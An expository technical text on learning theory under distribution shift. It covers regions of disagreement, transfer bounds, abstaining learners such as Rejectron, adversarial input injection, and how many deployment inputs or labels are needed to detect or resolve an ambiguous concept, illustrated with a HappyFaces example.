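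Balcan and colleagues count a mismatch between the class and the target as a form of noise. A² still works under such a mismatch, but it guarantees only that the classifier's error will be within ε of the lowest in H. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy note that the mismatch alone can force a learner to request on the order of 1/ε² labels, even if H has only two hypotheses and the labels themselves contain no noise. If each hypothesis is right on about half of the inputs where they differ, the learner has to measure a slight difference in accuracy, as it did with the biased coin.

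As with the version space, agreement outside the region guarantees a correct label only if the near-best set contains the target. The confidence level δ accounts for the risk that an unlucky sample excludes the best hypothesis from the set, but no choice of δ accounts for the possibility that the target is not in H.

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) analyses CAL without assuming that its hypotheses include the target, and the resulting guarantee covers only mistakes inside the region of disagreement. To find the others, a person searches for an example that every remaining hypothesis gets wrong. Such an example always lies outside the region and proves that the class is too simple, so the algorithm moves to a larger class from a list fixed in advance. If the search finds nothing, the bound on error inside the region also bounds the total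 error, provided that the person would have found a counterexample if one existed.

A check that takes less work is to label a random sample of deployment inputs from outside the region of disagreement. If all the surviving hypotheses label 300 such inputs correctly, we can be 95% confident that their error rate there is below 1%. But if they are wrong on one input in 1,000, a sample of 300 will contain none of their errors about 74% of the time.

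## The region under deployment inputs

Almost every bound so far limits P(DIS(V)), the region's probability under the training distribution. Such a bound may not hold for q = Q(DIS(V)), the region's probability under the deployment distribution.

In HappyFaces, the four surviving rules are at distance zero from one another under P, so even the smallest ball around the target contains all four, and more training images never separate them. P(DIS(V)) is zero, while q equals the mix rate of the deployment images. Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* has a validation set with equal numbers of all four kinds of image, which makes q 50%. With the same training data, q would range from zero for a deployment set without cross-type images to 100% for a set with only cross-type images.

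With thresholds, the mismatch is temporary. After 99 labels, the gap contains about 2% of uniform training inputs, but q is 100% if every deployment input falls in it. Further labels narrow the gap, so q shrinks towards zero if Q is fixed and spreads its probability smoothly over the line.

### The step that fails

The leave-one-out argument applies to n + 1 inputs from P. If the last input comes from Q instead, there are still at most s critical inputs, meaning inputs whose labels the others do not determine. But the argument also requires the last input to be as likely to be critical as any other. That holds only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them does not change their joint distribution. An input from Q is not exchangeable with inputs from P.

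With all sixteen HappyFaces rules, s is 4, so the bound for 9,999 training images is 4/10,000, or 0.04%. A cross-type image added to those 9,999 is always critical, because no training label determines its label. So q equals the mix rate, whatever n is. For the same reason, the share of critical inputs in a training set estimates P(DIS(V)) but not q.

Labels outside the region are still certain under Q if H contains the target, even when P and Q have no inputs in common, as Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues point out in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023). For example, if a threshold learner trains on inputs between 0 and 1 and some have the label 1, every surviving threshold gives the label 1 to all inputs between 10 and 11. If all deployment inputs lie there, q is zero.

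### Two transfer bounds

Two inequalities relate q to the region's training mass, P(DIS(V)). *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves both for any set of inputs that a classifier rejects, so they also hold for the region.

The first applies if no input is more than B times as likely under Q as under P. Adding up the probabilities of all the inputs in the region gives

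q ≤ B · P(DIS(V)).

The second uses the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. Since the region is such a set,

q ≤ P(DIS(V)) + TV(P, Q).

Suppose children make up 2% of the patients in a training set and 10% after deployment, and nothing else changes. Children are then five times as common, so B is 5, and the total variation distance is 8%.

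| Training mass of the region | Bound from B = 5 | Bound from TV = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 8.2% |
| 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 25% | 13% |

The first bound shrinks to zero along with the training mass. The second never falls below 8%, but it is tighter when the region is large.

Neither bound helps with HappyFaces. Cross-type images have probability zero under P and positive probability under Q, so no finite B exists. If the two kinds of matching image stay equally common, the total variation distance is exactly the mix rate, which is q. The second bound on q is then q itself, so we would have to know q already to calculate it.

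Harmless changes can also make total variation large. If every deployment image used a new typeface and none were cross-type, TV(P, Q) would be 1 and q would be zero. Total variation measures a kind of novelty, so a large value does not show that the concept is ambiguous.

Balcan and colleagues take the hypothesis class into account by adapting the disagreement coefficient. They measure the radius of the ball under P and the probability of its region under Q:

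Θ(ε) = sup over r > ε of Q(DIS(B_P(h\*, r))) / r.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and deployment inputs are uniform between 0.4 and 0.6. The ball of radius 0.01 contains the thresholds from 0.49 to 0.51, and 10% of deployment inputs fall in that range. The ratio is 10, compared with 2 when both distributions are the same. If training leaves only thresholds with an error of at most 1%, q is at most 10%, and this bound falls as the error falls. In HappyFaces, the ratio for small balls is the mix rate divided by r. Multiplying by r to bound q gives the mix rate, so this bound doesn't improve with more training data either.

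### Small disagreements and a large region

We can avoid the problem of transfer by measuring everything under Q. Let ρ be the largest disagreement between the target and any surviving hypothesis:

ρ = sup over h in V of Q(h(x) ≠ h\*(x)).

Let θ_Q be the ordinary disagreement coefficient with Q in place of P, both for the distance and for the region:

θ_Q = sup over r > 0 of Q(DIS(B_Q(h\*, r))) / r.

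In the realizable case, the two quantities bound q from both sides:

ρ ≤ q ≤ θ_Q · ρ.

The left-hand inequality holds because the target is in V. For any h in V, every input on which h differs from the target therefore lies in the region, so the probability of those inputs is at most q.

The right-hand inequality is the earlier bound P(DIS(V)) ≤ θ · r with Q in place of P and ρ as the radius, since V lies inside the ball B_Q(h\*, ρ). If ρ is zero, the same argument works for every positive radius, so q is also zero as long as θ_Q is finite.

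In HappyFaces, if the expression rule is the target, the caption rule differs from it on every cross-type image. A single rival thus accounts for the whole region, and ρ = q.

At the other extreme, suppose the training data come from one hospital and the deployment inputs come equally often from 1,000 others. H contains the target and, for each new hospital, one rule that reverses the target's labels there and matches the target everywhere else. The training data cannot rule out any of these rules. Each one differs from the target on 0.1% of deployment inputs, so ρ is 0.1%. Every deployment input has a rule that disagrees with the target on it, so q is 100%, and θ_Q is 1,000. The coefficient thus limits how large a region many small disagreements can add up to.

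The inequality also shows when a large region must contain a substantial disagreement. If q is 10% and θ_Q is 4, then ρ is at least 2.5%. If θ_Q is instead 1,000, ρ could be as low as 0.01%, and comparing two classifiers would probably miss the region.

We don't know the target in practice, but the derivation works for any reference hypothesis in V, such as the trained classifier, if we also centre the balls on it. By the triangle inequality, moving the centre changes ρ by a factor of at most two, but it may change θ_Q much more.

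The disagreement coefficient for training inputs, θ_P, cannot replace the coefficient for deployment inputs, θ_Q. If the target is the interval from 0.45 to 0.55 and training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, θ_P is 10. If deployment inputs are uniform between 0 and 10, the same interval contains 1% of them, and θ_Q is 100.

### Abstaining when inputs come from elsewhere

Goldwasser and colleagues asked what a learner can guarantee when Q may be any distribution. The learner must be able to abstain, since samples from P may give no information about the inputs from Q. It also needs a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs. In their model, PQ learning, the learner must have a small probability of answering a deployment input wrongly and a small probability of abstaining on an input from P. No learner can guarantee that it will rarely abstain under Q, because all the deployment inputs might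 be cross-type images. But its abstention rate under Q exceeds its rate under P by at most TV(P, Q), by the second transfer bound.

Unlabelled deployment inputs can help a learner decide where to abstain. Suppose the target concept is an interval and the learner has 1,000 training inputs, all labelled 0. Every other input is then in the region of disagreement, so a learner that abstained throughout the region would answer almost nothing. The learner can instead count how many deployment inputs fall in each gap between neighbouring training inputs, abstain in any gap that holds more than k of them, and answer 0 everywhere else. The target interval has to fit inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k mistakes on the deployment sample. With 1,000 deployment inputs and k = 20, the error is at most 2%. If the deployment inputs come from P, the chance that any gap holds more than 20 of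 them is below one in 2,000.

Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows when the labels are correct:

1. Train a classifier h that fits the training labels.
2. Among all the hypotheses that also fit, find the one that differs from h on the most deployment inputs that the learner still accepts.
3. If it differs on more than a share ε of the deployment sample, abstain wherever the two differ and go back to step 2.
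4. Otherwise, stop and use h on the remaining inputs.

Both classifiers in step 3 belong to V, so Rejectron abstains only inside the region of disagreement. It may not cover the whole region, because it stops once no single rival differs from h on more than a share ε. It therefore limits the largest disagreement among accepted inputs instead of q. If h is the caption rule, the expression rule differs from it on every cross-type image. With a mix rate of 10% and an ε of 1%, Rejectron abstains on all of those images. In the example with 1,000 hospitals, no rival differs from h on more than 0.2% of inputs, so with the same ε Rejectron would typically not abstain on any input.

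The limit on errors holds because the target is one of the hypotheses that step 2 searches. If h were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a fraction ε of the sample, step 2 would find the target or a hypothesis that differs from h even more, and the algorithm would continue. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never abstains on a training input, so with enough training data it rarely abstains on new inputs drawn from P.

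With n labelled and n unlabelled inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error under Q is at most 2ε and the abstention rate under P is at most ε, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals, with a million inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 3.1% and the abstention rate at most 1.5%. The result depends on the VC dimension, so it covers intervals despite their infinite star number. The bound shrinks roughly as √(d/n), compared with d/n when P and Q are the same. A matching lower bound shows that no learner can improve on this rate in general, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

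The guarantee weakens when no hypothesis is perfect. If the best hypothesis has an error rate of up to η under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error rate under Q and its abstention rate under P both stay below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this bound is 5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues also trained a classifier on eight handwritten lower-case letters and tested on a sample in which half the images were either capitals or near-copies of images that the classifier got wrong. SelectiveNet, a rejection method that does not use deployment inputs, did well on the capitals but failed on the near-copies. A simple alternative, which trained a second classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs, worked on both. This alternative detects novelty and does not compare rival hypotheses, so the experiment does not test Rejectron itself.

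### The cost of finding rivals

In step 2, Rejectron copies each training input n + 1 times with its usual label, adds each accepted deployment input once with the opposite of h's label, and looks for the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on these examples. Finding this hypothesis is hard even for linear classifiers.

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) reduced the requirement to a fitting procedure that tolerates noise in only one of the two labels. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first splits inputs into two slices by the label the trained classifier gives them. In the slice labelled 0, it looks for hypotheses that assign 1 to many deployment inputs but to almost no training inputs whose true label is 0. It abstains on the inputs there that these hypotheses label 1, then does the same for the other slice with the labels reversed.

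In HappyFaces, if the trained classifier classifies by caption, the first slice contains the images captioned SAD. Within that slice, the expression rule perfectly separates the cross-type images, which it labels 1, from the training images, which it labels 0. Without slicing, the algorithm would need a rule that labels both kinds of cross-type image 1 and both kinds of matching image 0, and none of the four surviving rules does this.

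For some classes, such as parity rules, abstaining on the whole region is efficient and sufficient. A parity rule gives 1 when an odd number of certain bits are 1. The labels of two inputs determine the label of their bitwise sum, so Kalai and Kanade's learner answers only on inputs that are sums of training inputs. It abstains on the rest, which are exactly the region of disagreement. With 100 bits, the star number is 100, so after 9,999 labels the region contains at most 1% of training inputs on average. By contrast, conjunctions are easy to learn without a shift, but an efficient PQ learner for them would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

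A learner could also make a coarser decision and accept or reject the whole deployment sample. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that an efficient method for this decision yields an efficient method for abstaining on single inputs, if both must work for every P and Q. Abstaining on single inputs is hard for linear classifiers, so the coarse decision is hard for them too. It becomes tractable if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the deployment sample. Under assumptions about P, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an efficient PQ learner for classes whose rules have close upper and lower bounds that are low-degree polynomials.

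### Injected inputs

In PQ learning, the labelled inputs all come from P. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream in which an adversary may replace any input from P with one of its own choice. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label, but never finds out which inputs the adversary chose. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, and so does every abstention on an input from P, but abstentions on injected inputs do not.

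If the learner had to answer every round, the adversary could keep choosing inputs in the remaining gap between thresholds and force a mistake in a constant share of rounds. A learner that abstains on every input in the region makes no mistakes, and over T rounds it abstains on an average of at most 2 log T inputs from P. The leave-one-out argument still works because the inputs from P remain exchangeable with one another, and correctly labelled injections can only shrink V.

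For classes with an infinite star number, abstaining throughout the region can produce too many abstentions. If the learner knows P, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues can keep the total number of mistakes and unnecessary abstentions to order d² log T. It uses the probability that V can label k random inputs in every possible way, as *Activized Learning* does.

Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that this result requires knowledge of P. Without it, the total can be at least of order √T even for a class of VC dimension 1. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while the natural logarithm of T is about 14.

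The inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each hypothesis labels 1 the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf. The rounds fall into about √T blocks. In each block, the inputs are random children of the next node on the target's path, and only one of about √T children continues that path. The inputs in one randomly chosen block come from P, and the adversary injects the rest. The learner can't tell which block contains the inputs from P. If it abstains, there is a chance of about 1/√T that the input came from P. If it answers 0, the chance of a mistake is also of order 1/√T. The expected loss is therefore about 1/√T per round whichever it chooses, or about √T over T rounds.

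A developer with a clean training set has samples from P, so this lower bound does not apply directly. Edelman and Goel leave open how many samples are needed to recover the better rate. For straight lines in the plane, they give an algorithm that requires no knowledge of P and whose total is of order T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. It is also unknown whether a learner can do anything similar in three or more dimensions.

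### Labels from several distributions

A developer who expects a shift can collect inputs from several places before deployment. In *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) studied active learners that must reach an error of at most ε on each of k distributions. A learner that simply pools the inputs and learns from the average distribution needs a pooled error of at most ε/k to guarantee ε on every distribution, because each one supplies only 1/k of the pool.

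That stricter requirement can make the disagreement coefficient k times larger. If the target is an interval of width zero and ε is 1%, the coefficient is 100 for each smooth distribution. With ten sources, the pooled error must be at most 0.1%, which raises the coefficient to 1,000.

Zhang and Zhou keep the sources separate while shrinking a single version space. When labels are correct, their algorithm needs a number of labels of order

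θ_max · (d + k) · log(1/ε),

apart from further logarithmic factors, where θ_max is the largest coefficient among the k distributions. An earlier bound had kd in place of d + k, which is 100 instead of 20 when both are 10. They also prove that the new bound is optimal in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

The guarantee also holds for any deployment distribution that is a mixture of the sources, because the error on a mixture is an average of the errors on its parts. For HappyFaces, the learner would have to distinguish the four rules if one source had enough cross-type images of both kinds.

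## How many deployment inputs are needed

Suppose training is over, the version space V no longer changes, and deployment inputs arrive one at a time as independent draws from Q. The number of inputs it takes to notice an ambiguous concept depends on the task, which may be to:

- meet at least one input in the region of disagreement,
- conclude from a sample without disagreements that the region is rare,
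- measure the largest disagreement among the surviving hypotheses and compare it with a baseline, or
- find out which surviving hypothesis is the target.

Only the last task requires labels.

### Meeting the region

A deployment input misses the region with probability 1 − q, so m independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − q)^m. To meet the region with probability at least 1 − δ, we need (1 − q)^m ≤ δ, which gives

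m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − q)).

Since −ln(1 − q) is never less than q, ln(1/δ)/q inputs are always enough.

| Deployment mass, q | Inputs for a 95% chance | Inputs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

In HappyFaces, q is the mix rate, so if it is 10%, a sample of 29 unlabelled images will probably include a cross-type one. Someone has to run the double fit on each image to notice it.

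If both fits succeed, the input is certainly in the region, so there is no false-alarm rate to control and the search can stop.

Comparing the classifier with a single rival can take many more inputs, because the relevant probability is then the share of inputs on which that rival differs, which may be far below q. In the earlier example with 1,000 hospitals, every deployment input is in the region, so a double fit detects the ambiguity on the first input. A rival chosen in advance differs from the target at only one hospital, and detecting that difference with 95% probability takes 2,995 inputs.

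### A sample without disagreements

The same formula lets us draw a conclusion when nothing turns up. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use it for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. If m inputs all miss the region, the exact upper limit on q with confidence 1 − δ is

1 − δ^(1/m).

At 95% confidence this bound is about 3/m, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 300 inputs without a disagreement, q is below 1% with 95% confidence.

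Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that at a certain dose causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. They ask how many patients a pilot study needs to show, at 90% confidence, that an added treatment brings the rate below 31%. If no patient loses hearing, the upper confidence limit is 32% after six patients and 28% after seven, so the study needs seven. They warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless. *Missing data as data* likewise treats the rule of three as a measure of how far absence of evidence can serve as evidence of absence.

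The limit on q does not contain the VC dimension or the number of surviving hypotheses, even though V may be infinite. To see why, take the trained classifier as the reference hypothesis. If an input is in the region, two hypotheses in V give it different labels. There are only two labels, so one of those hypotheses must differ from the reference. Conversely, if some hypothesis in V differs from the reference on an input, that input is in the region by definition. The following two events are therefore the same:

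- No surviving hypothesis disagrees with the reference anywhere in the sample.
- No input in the sample fell in the region.

If each deployment input independently falls in the region of disagreement with probability q, the probability that m inputs all miss it is exactly (1 − q)^m. This holds however many hypotheses produced the region, because it is a single set. If all m inputs miss it, q is at most about 3/m with 95% confidence. The same bound applies to the disagreement rate of every hypothesis in V, since these hypotheses can differ from the reference only inside the region.

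The number of inputs depends on class size again if the sample must detect every rival that differs substantially from the reference. A rival that differs from the reference on a share ε of inputs agrees with it on all m sampled inputs with probability (1 − ε)^m, and with many rivals, the sample may detect some and miss others. The bound on the error of every hypothesis in V, which *Majority-of-Three* (2024) also uses, applies to the undetected rivals with the reference in place of the target. Detecting every rival whose rate of disagreement with the reference is above ε therefore takes on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε inputs.

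In the example with 1,000 hospitals, one input is enough to expose a rival, which is all that detecting ambiguity requires. A test set meant to separate all the surviving concepts has to expose every rival, so it must include every hospital. Sampling every hospital takes about 7,500 inputs on average.

A developer can also update the limit on q after every input without weakening the guarantee. For a given q, the limit can be wrong only once m is large enough that (1 − q)^m is at most δ. The developer will announce a wrong limit at any point only if every input up to the first such m misses the region, which has probability at most δ.

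The calculation requires V to be fixed before anyone looks at the deployment sample. A developer who examined the sample first could drop rules from H until no disagreement remained, whatever the value of q. The inputs must also be independent. Three hundred consecutive frames from one video may all show the same scene and provide little more evidence than a single frame. The limit does not cover mistakes that all the surviving hypotheses share, as in the example of people smiling through tears.

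### Comparing the largest disagreement with a baseline

With noisy labels, the near-best set replaces the version space. Its members usually disagree about some ordinary training inputs, so disagreements in deployment are to be expected. A developer can instead check whether they are larger than the disagreements on training inputs.

Let the baseline b be the largest share of inputs from P on which a surviving hypothesis differs from the reference, and let ρ be the largest such share under Q. The task is to raise an alarm if ρ is at least b + gap, and to stay silent if it is at most b. The number of inputs follows in four steps:

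1. Each surviving hypothesis differs from the reference on some set of inputs. The collection of these sets has the same VC dimension as the surviving hypotheses, because comparing labels with a fixed reference turns each pattern of labels into exactly one pattern of agreements and disagreements. That dimension is at most d.
2. A theorem by Talagrand, which *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) states for error rates, applies to any such collection. With high probability, every observed rate in a sample of m inputs is within c√((d + ln(1/δ))/m) of its true value, where c is a constant.
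3. If every observed rate is that close to its true value, so is the largest one.
4. The alarm can therefore go off when the largest observed rate exceeds b + gap/2. It works if no rate is off by more than gap/2, so we set the expression in step 2 equal to gap/2 and solve for m.

The result is

m of order (d + ln(1/δ)) / gap².

If the baseline also comes from a sample, allowing for error in both estimates changes only the constant. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proves a requirement of this form for a monitor that tracks the largest disagreement with a deployed model.

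In *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) trace how this kind of bound grows with the class. Estimating one average to within ε takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² samples. Estimating N averages at once adds ln N to ln(1/δ), and for an infinite class, the VC dimension d replaces ln N. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's original argument required d log(1/ε) instead of d. Later work removed the logarithm, giving the best possible order in the worst case.

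If b is known, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 2 ln(2N/δ)/gap² inputs are enough for a finite number N of rivals. The table uses δ = 0.05.

| Rivals | Inputs for a gap of 5 points | Inputs for a gap of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,952 | 73,778 |
| 1,000 | 8,478 | 211,933 |
| 1,000,000 | 14,004 | 350,088 |

Increasing the number of rivals from one to a million multiplies the number of deployment inputs needed by less than five, while shrinking the gap from 5 points to 1 multiplies it by 25.

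A very flexible class can still make the measurement meaningless. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and for every set of 100,000 of them, some rival differs from the reference on exactly that set. The true value of ρ is 10%, but in any sample of 1,000 inputs, some rival differs from the reference on every one, so the largest observed rate is 100%. A sample of 1,000 training inputs would also give 100%, so a developer comparing the two would see no change. The VC dimension of this set of rivals is 100,000, and the observed maximum becomes informative only when the sample size is at least comparable to that.

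Estimating q avoids this problem because the region is a single set. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 inputs are enough to estimate q to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, for any class. But in the example with a million inputs, the estimate would be 100%, because every input has rivals that disagree about it.

A baseline above zero is expensive even with one rival. Suppose we want to detect a rise of one percentage point, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the rise:

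| Baseline | Rate to detect | Approximate number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 299 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,550 |
| 10% | 11% | 10,200 |

With a baseline of zero, a single disagreement is enough to show that the rate is above the baseline. With a baseline of 10%, the developer expects about 1,020 disagreements in 10,200 inputs and must distinguish that from 1,122, a rate of 11%, although chance alone often shifts the count by 30 or more. These figures are lower than those from Hoeffding's inequality because it also covers rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest.

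The same effect appears for whole classes of hypotheses. A lemma in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) shows that, with high probability, the observed error is within a factor of two of the true error for every hypothesis whose true error is above a constant times (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n. If we apply this to disagreement rates and the baseline is zero, the number of inputs needed grows roughly as 1/gap instead of 1/gap².

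### Telling the surviving concepts apart

The number of labels needed to find the target depends heavily on the class. In one example, each input has ten features that can be 0 or 1. In training, all ten features always agree, and the label is their shared value. In deployment, the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so there are 1,024 equally likely kinds of input.

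First let H contain ten rules, each of which copies one feature and fits the training labels. The rules all agree on an input only when its features are all equal, so the region of disagreement contains 1,022 of the 1,024 kinds of input, and q is 99.8%. Now let H contain every Boolean function of the ten features. Training fixes the labels of two kinds of input and leaves the other 1,022 free, so the region is the same. For either class, one deployment input is enough to give a 99.8% chance of landing in the region.

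The number of labels needed is very different. The learner can find out which half of the features contains the right one by getting a label for an input whose first five features are 1 and last five are 0. It can then split the remaining five into three and two, and continue. The number of candidates falls from ten to five, then to at most three, two and one, so four labels are enough. No method can guarantee success with three, because three labels have only eight possible patterns, fewer than the ten candidates.

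For the Boolean functions, each label determines the value on one kind of input and gives no information about the others, so identifying the target takes 1,022 labels. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5% still takes 971 labels, because the target could differ from the learner's guess on every unlabelled kind.

Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, studies the strategy of always requesting the label of the input that splits the surviving hypotheses most evenly. In the worst case, each label eliminates at most half of the hypotheses, so identifying one of N hypotheses takes at least log₂ N labels. Both classes reach this minimum. The class with 10 surviving hypotheses needs four labels, which is log₂ 10 rounded up, and the Boolean functions need 1,022 because 2^1,022 of them survive training.

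Other problems need far more labels than the minimum. Suppose that in every deployment input nine features agree and one differs. A label shows only whether the differing feature is the one that matters. If it isn't, the learner rules out only that feature. Identifying the right feature among ten therefore takes up to nine labels, and 5.4 on average if each feature is equally likely to be right. Nine of these inputs form a star set around any one of the rules.

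The error rate from choosing the wrong rule also changes. Two of the rules differ on half of the inputs when the features are independent, but on only 20% when a single feature departs from the rest. Resolving the Boolean functions for deployment takes fewer labels in the second case, because only 20 kinds of input occur and 20 labels cover them all.

Nowak gives a similar example with N non-overlapping intervals, where each hypothesis labels one interval 1 and everything else 0. No method does better than checking the intervals one at a time. If the learner could ask whether the right interval lies anywhere within a longer stretch, log₂ N questions, rounded up, would be enough. For straight boundaries, Nowak proves that even splits are nearly always available if the learner can ask about any point in space. Identifying one of 1,000 such boundaries then takes at most 18 labels, compared with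 a minimum of ten.

The search needs more labels when labellers make mistakes. If a labeller is wrong 10% of the time, four single labels are all right only about 66% of the time. Nowak's simplest remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. With five independent answers per question, the ten-feature search takes 20 labels and succeeds about 97% of the time. Asking the same confused person five times would not help, because the answers would not be independent. Nowak also gives a method that lowers the weight of a hypothesis after a contrary answer instead of discarding it. For suitable classes, this method needs only on the order of log(N/δ) labels.

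### The effect of a larger class

With independent features, any k of the single-feature rules disagree unless all k features have the same value, so q is 1 − 2^(1 − k). The table compares classes of different sizes.

| Hypothesis class | Deployment mass, q | Inputs to meet the region (95%) | Labels to find the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single-feature rules | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| Three single-feature rules | 75% | 3 | 2 |
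| Ten single-feature rules | 99.8% | 1 | 4 |
| All Boolean functions | 99.8% | 1 | 1,022 |

Adding hypotheses that fit the training labels can only enlarge the region of disagreement, which makes a disagreement easier to find but less informative. When there are only two rules, a disagreement means that two particular features conflict, and a person can look at the input and decide which one matters. If the hypotheses include all Boolean functions, the test becomes a novelty detector that flags any kind of input that did not occur in training.

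A larger class usually needs more labels too. It never needs fewer, because any series of questions that separates the larger set of hypotheses also separates the smaller one. Sometimes the number stays the same, as when four labels could be enough to distinguish either ten or sixteen single-feature rules.

Labels also shrink the region much less when the class is large. In the longest search through the ten single-feature rules, q falls from 99.8% to 93.75%, 75%, 50% and then zero. After four labels, the region for the class of all Boolean functions still contains 99.4% of deployment inputs.

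These figures depend on conflicts being common. If instead 99% of deployment inputs look like training inputs and only 1% have independent features, a 95% chance of drawing at least one input from the region of disagreement requires 299 inputs for both large classes. Finding suitable inputs for the four labels takes about 900 inputs on average in the longest search. For the Boolean functions, a developer would need about 770,000 inputs to collect all 1,022 free kinds. Detecting the ambiguity therefore takes the same number of inputs in both classes, but resolving it takes more than 800 times as many in the larger class.

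The smaller class can require fewer labels because it excludes the correct rule. Suppose the labellers mean "at least six of the ten features are 1". This rule fits the training data, but it is not in the class of single-feature rules. A learner confined to that class can still ask its four questions, and every series of answers leaves exactly one rule. The region of disagreement is then empty, even though the remaining rule is wrong on 38% of deployment inputs.

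The earlier check for missing concepts, labelling random inputs from outside the region, needs few labels here. With an error rate of 38%, seven labels have about a 96% chance of exposing the mistake. The developer can therefore use a small class to find a candidate with little work, then check it without relying on the class.

### Whether the pool contains the right inputs

In the search through ten rules, the learner needs inputs that split the remaining candidates evenly. These are common when the features are independent, since a quarter of all inputs have exactly five features equal to 1. Even the longest search takes about nine unlabelled inputs on average. If the learner instead required four particular inputs chosen in advance, it would need about 2,100.

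A membership query is an input that the learner makes up instead of choosing from the pool. Papers that count labels often assume an unlimited pool. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* makes this assumption and leaves open how many unlabelled inputs its methods need, though it describes the number as likely to be very large.

Sharma investigates when a pool can replace membership queries for linear separators whose boundary passes through the origin, assuming correct labels. Only the direction of an input from the origin matters for such a separator, and two conditions on the directions are enough:

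- No flat boundary through the origin has positive probability.
- Every range of directions, however narrow, has positive probability when counted together with the opposite directions. An input in the opposite direction is just as useful because it has the opposite label.

Under these conditions, the label bound from the earlier discussion of heavy-tailed distributions holds for every distribution and every target. This bound is within logarithmic factors of the number of labels needed when learning with membership queries. The number of unlabelled inputs needed is finite but depends on the distribution.

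Complete correlation violates the second condition. If two features are always equal in training, P contains no inputs in which one is positive and the other negative.

Sharma proves that the second condition cannot simply be dropped. The proof uses N small clusters of inputs, arranged so that for each cluster some separator gives it one label and all the others the opposite label. The distribution can even be smooth and symmetric. A learner restricted to the pool needs at least N/2 labels, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs and full knowledge of the distribution, because each available input tests a single candidate, as with the features that conflict one at a time. With membership queries, 1 + log₂ N labels, rounded up, are enough. For 1,000 clusters, the learner restricted to the pool needs at least 500 labels, while 11 are enough with membership queries.

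The two conditions can also apply to different distributions, the first to the one on which the classifier must perform well and the second to the one that supplies inputs for labelling. In principle, a developer could therefore label only training inputs and still obtain a separator that works in deployment, even if P and Q have no inputs in common. This requires that the training distribution cover every direction and that the target be a linear separator. The result does not extend to a class that can fit any labels.

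Even when both conditions hold, no pool size chosen in advance is large enough for every distribution. For any limit U on the number of unlabelled inputs and any error ε up to 1/32, Sharma constructs a distribution that satisfies both conditions but forces the learner to request at least 1/(10ε) labels. The construction starts from small clusters like those above and adds a component that supplies the missing directions with a total probability of 1/(100U). For a pool of a million inputs, that probability is one in 100 million, so the pool has a 99% chance of containing no inputs from the added component. Because the distribution depends on U, the result does not show that any single distribution requires this many labels at every finite pool size.

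An efficient search needs an input that divides the remaining hypotheses well. If such inputs have probability a, finding one with probability 1 − δ takes about ln(1/δ)/a draws. This is the same formula as for meeting the region of disagreement, with a in place of q, the region's probability. An input falls in the region if the hypotheses disagree on it at all, so a can be far smaller than q. Sharma describes this as the difference between how informative an input is and how available it is.

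Adding unlabeled inputs may reduce the number of labels needed only slowly. Sharma cites a 2024 result by Diakonikolas and colleagues for normally distributed inputs and linear boundaries that need not pass through the origin. If the rarer label has probability b, a learner with a pool of M inputs needs at least on the order of d/(b log M) labels to reach an error of b/2, ignoring smaller factors. Enlarging the pool from a thousand inputs to a million only halves this lower bound.

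Sharma also considers a model that generates reasoning steps while an expert judges whether they are valid. The judgments are used as labels to train an automatic verifier. In one constructed family with 1,024 possible targets, ten expert judgments are enough to identify the right target, but the learner needs a pool on the order of 1,000 reasoning states to find the ten to ask about. Learning by imitating successful traces takes on the order of 1,000 demonstrations, while an interactive learner needs only ten states and ten judgments.

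## Approximating the region with neural networks

The double fit needs a training run for every input and is unreliable for neural networks. Researchers therefore train a few networks that fit the training labels and push them to disagree on a whole batch of unlabelled deployment inputs. The training objective has the form

loss on the training labels + weight × penalty for agreeing on deployment inputs.

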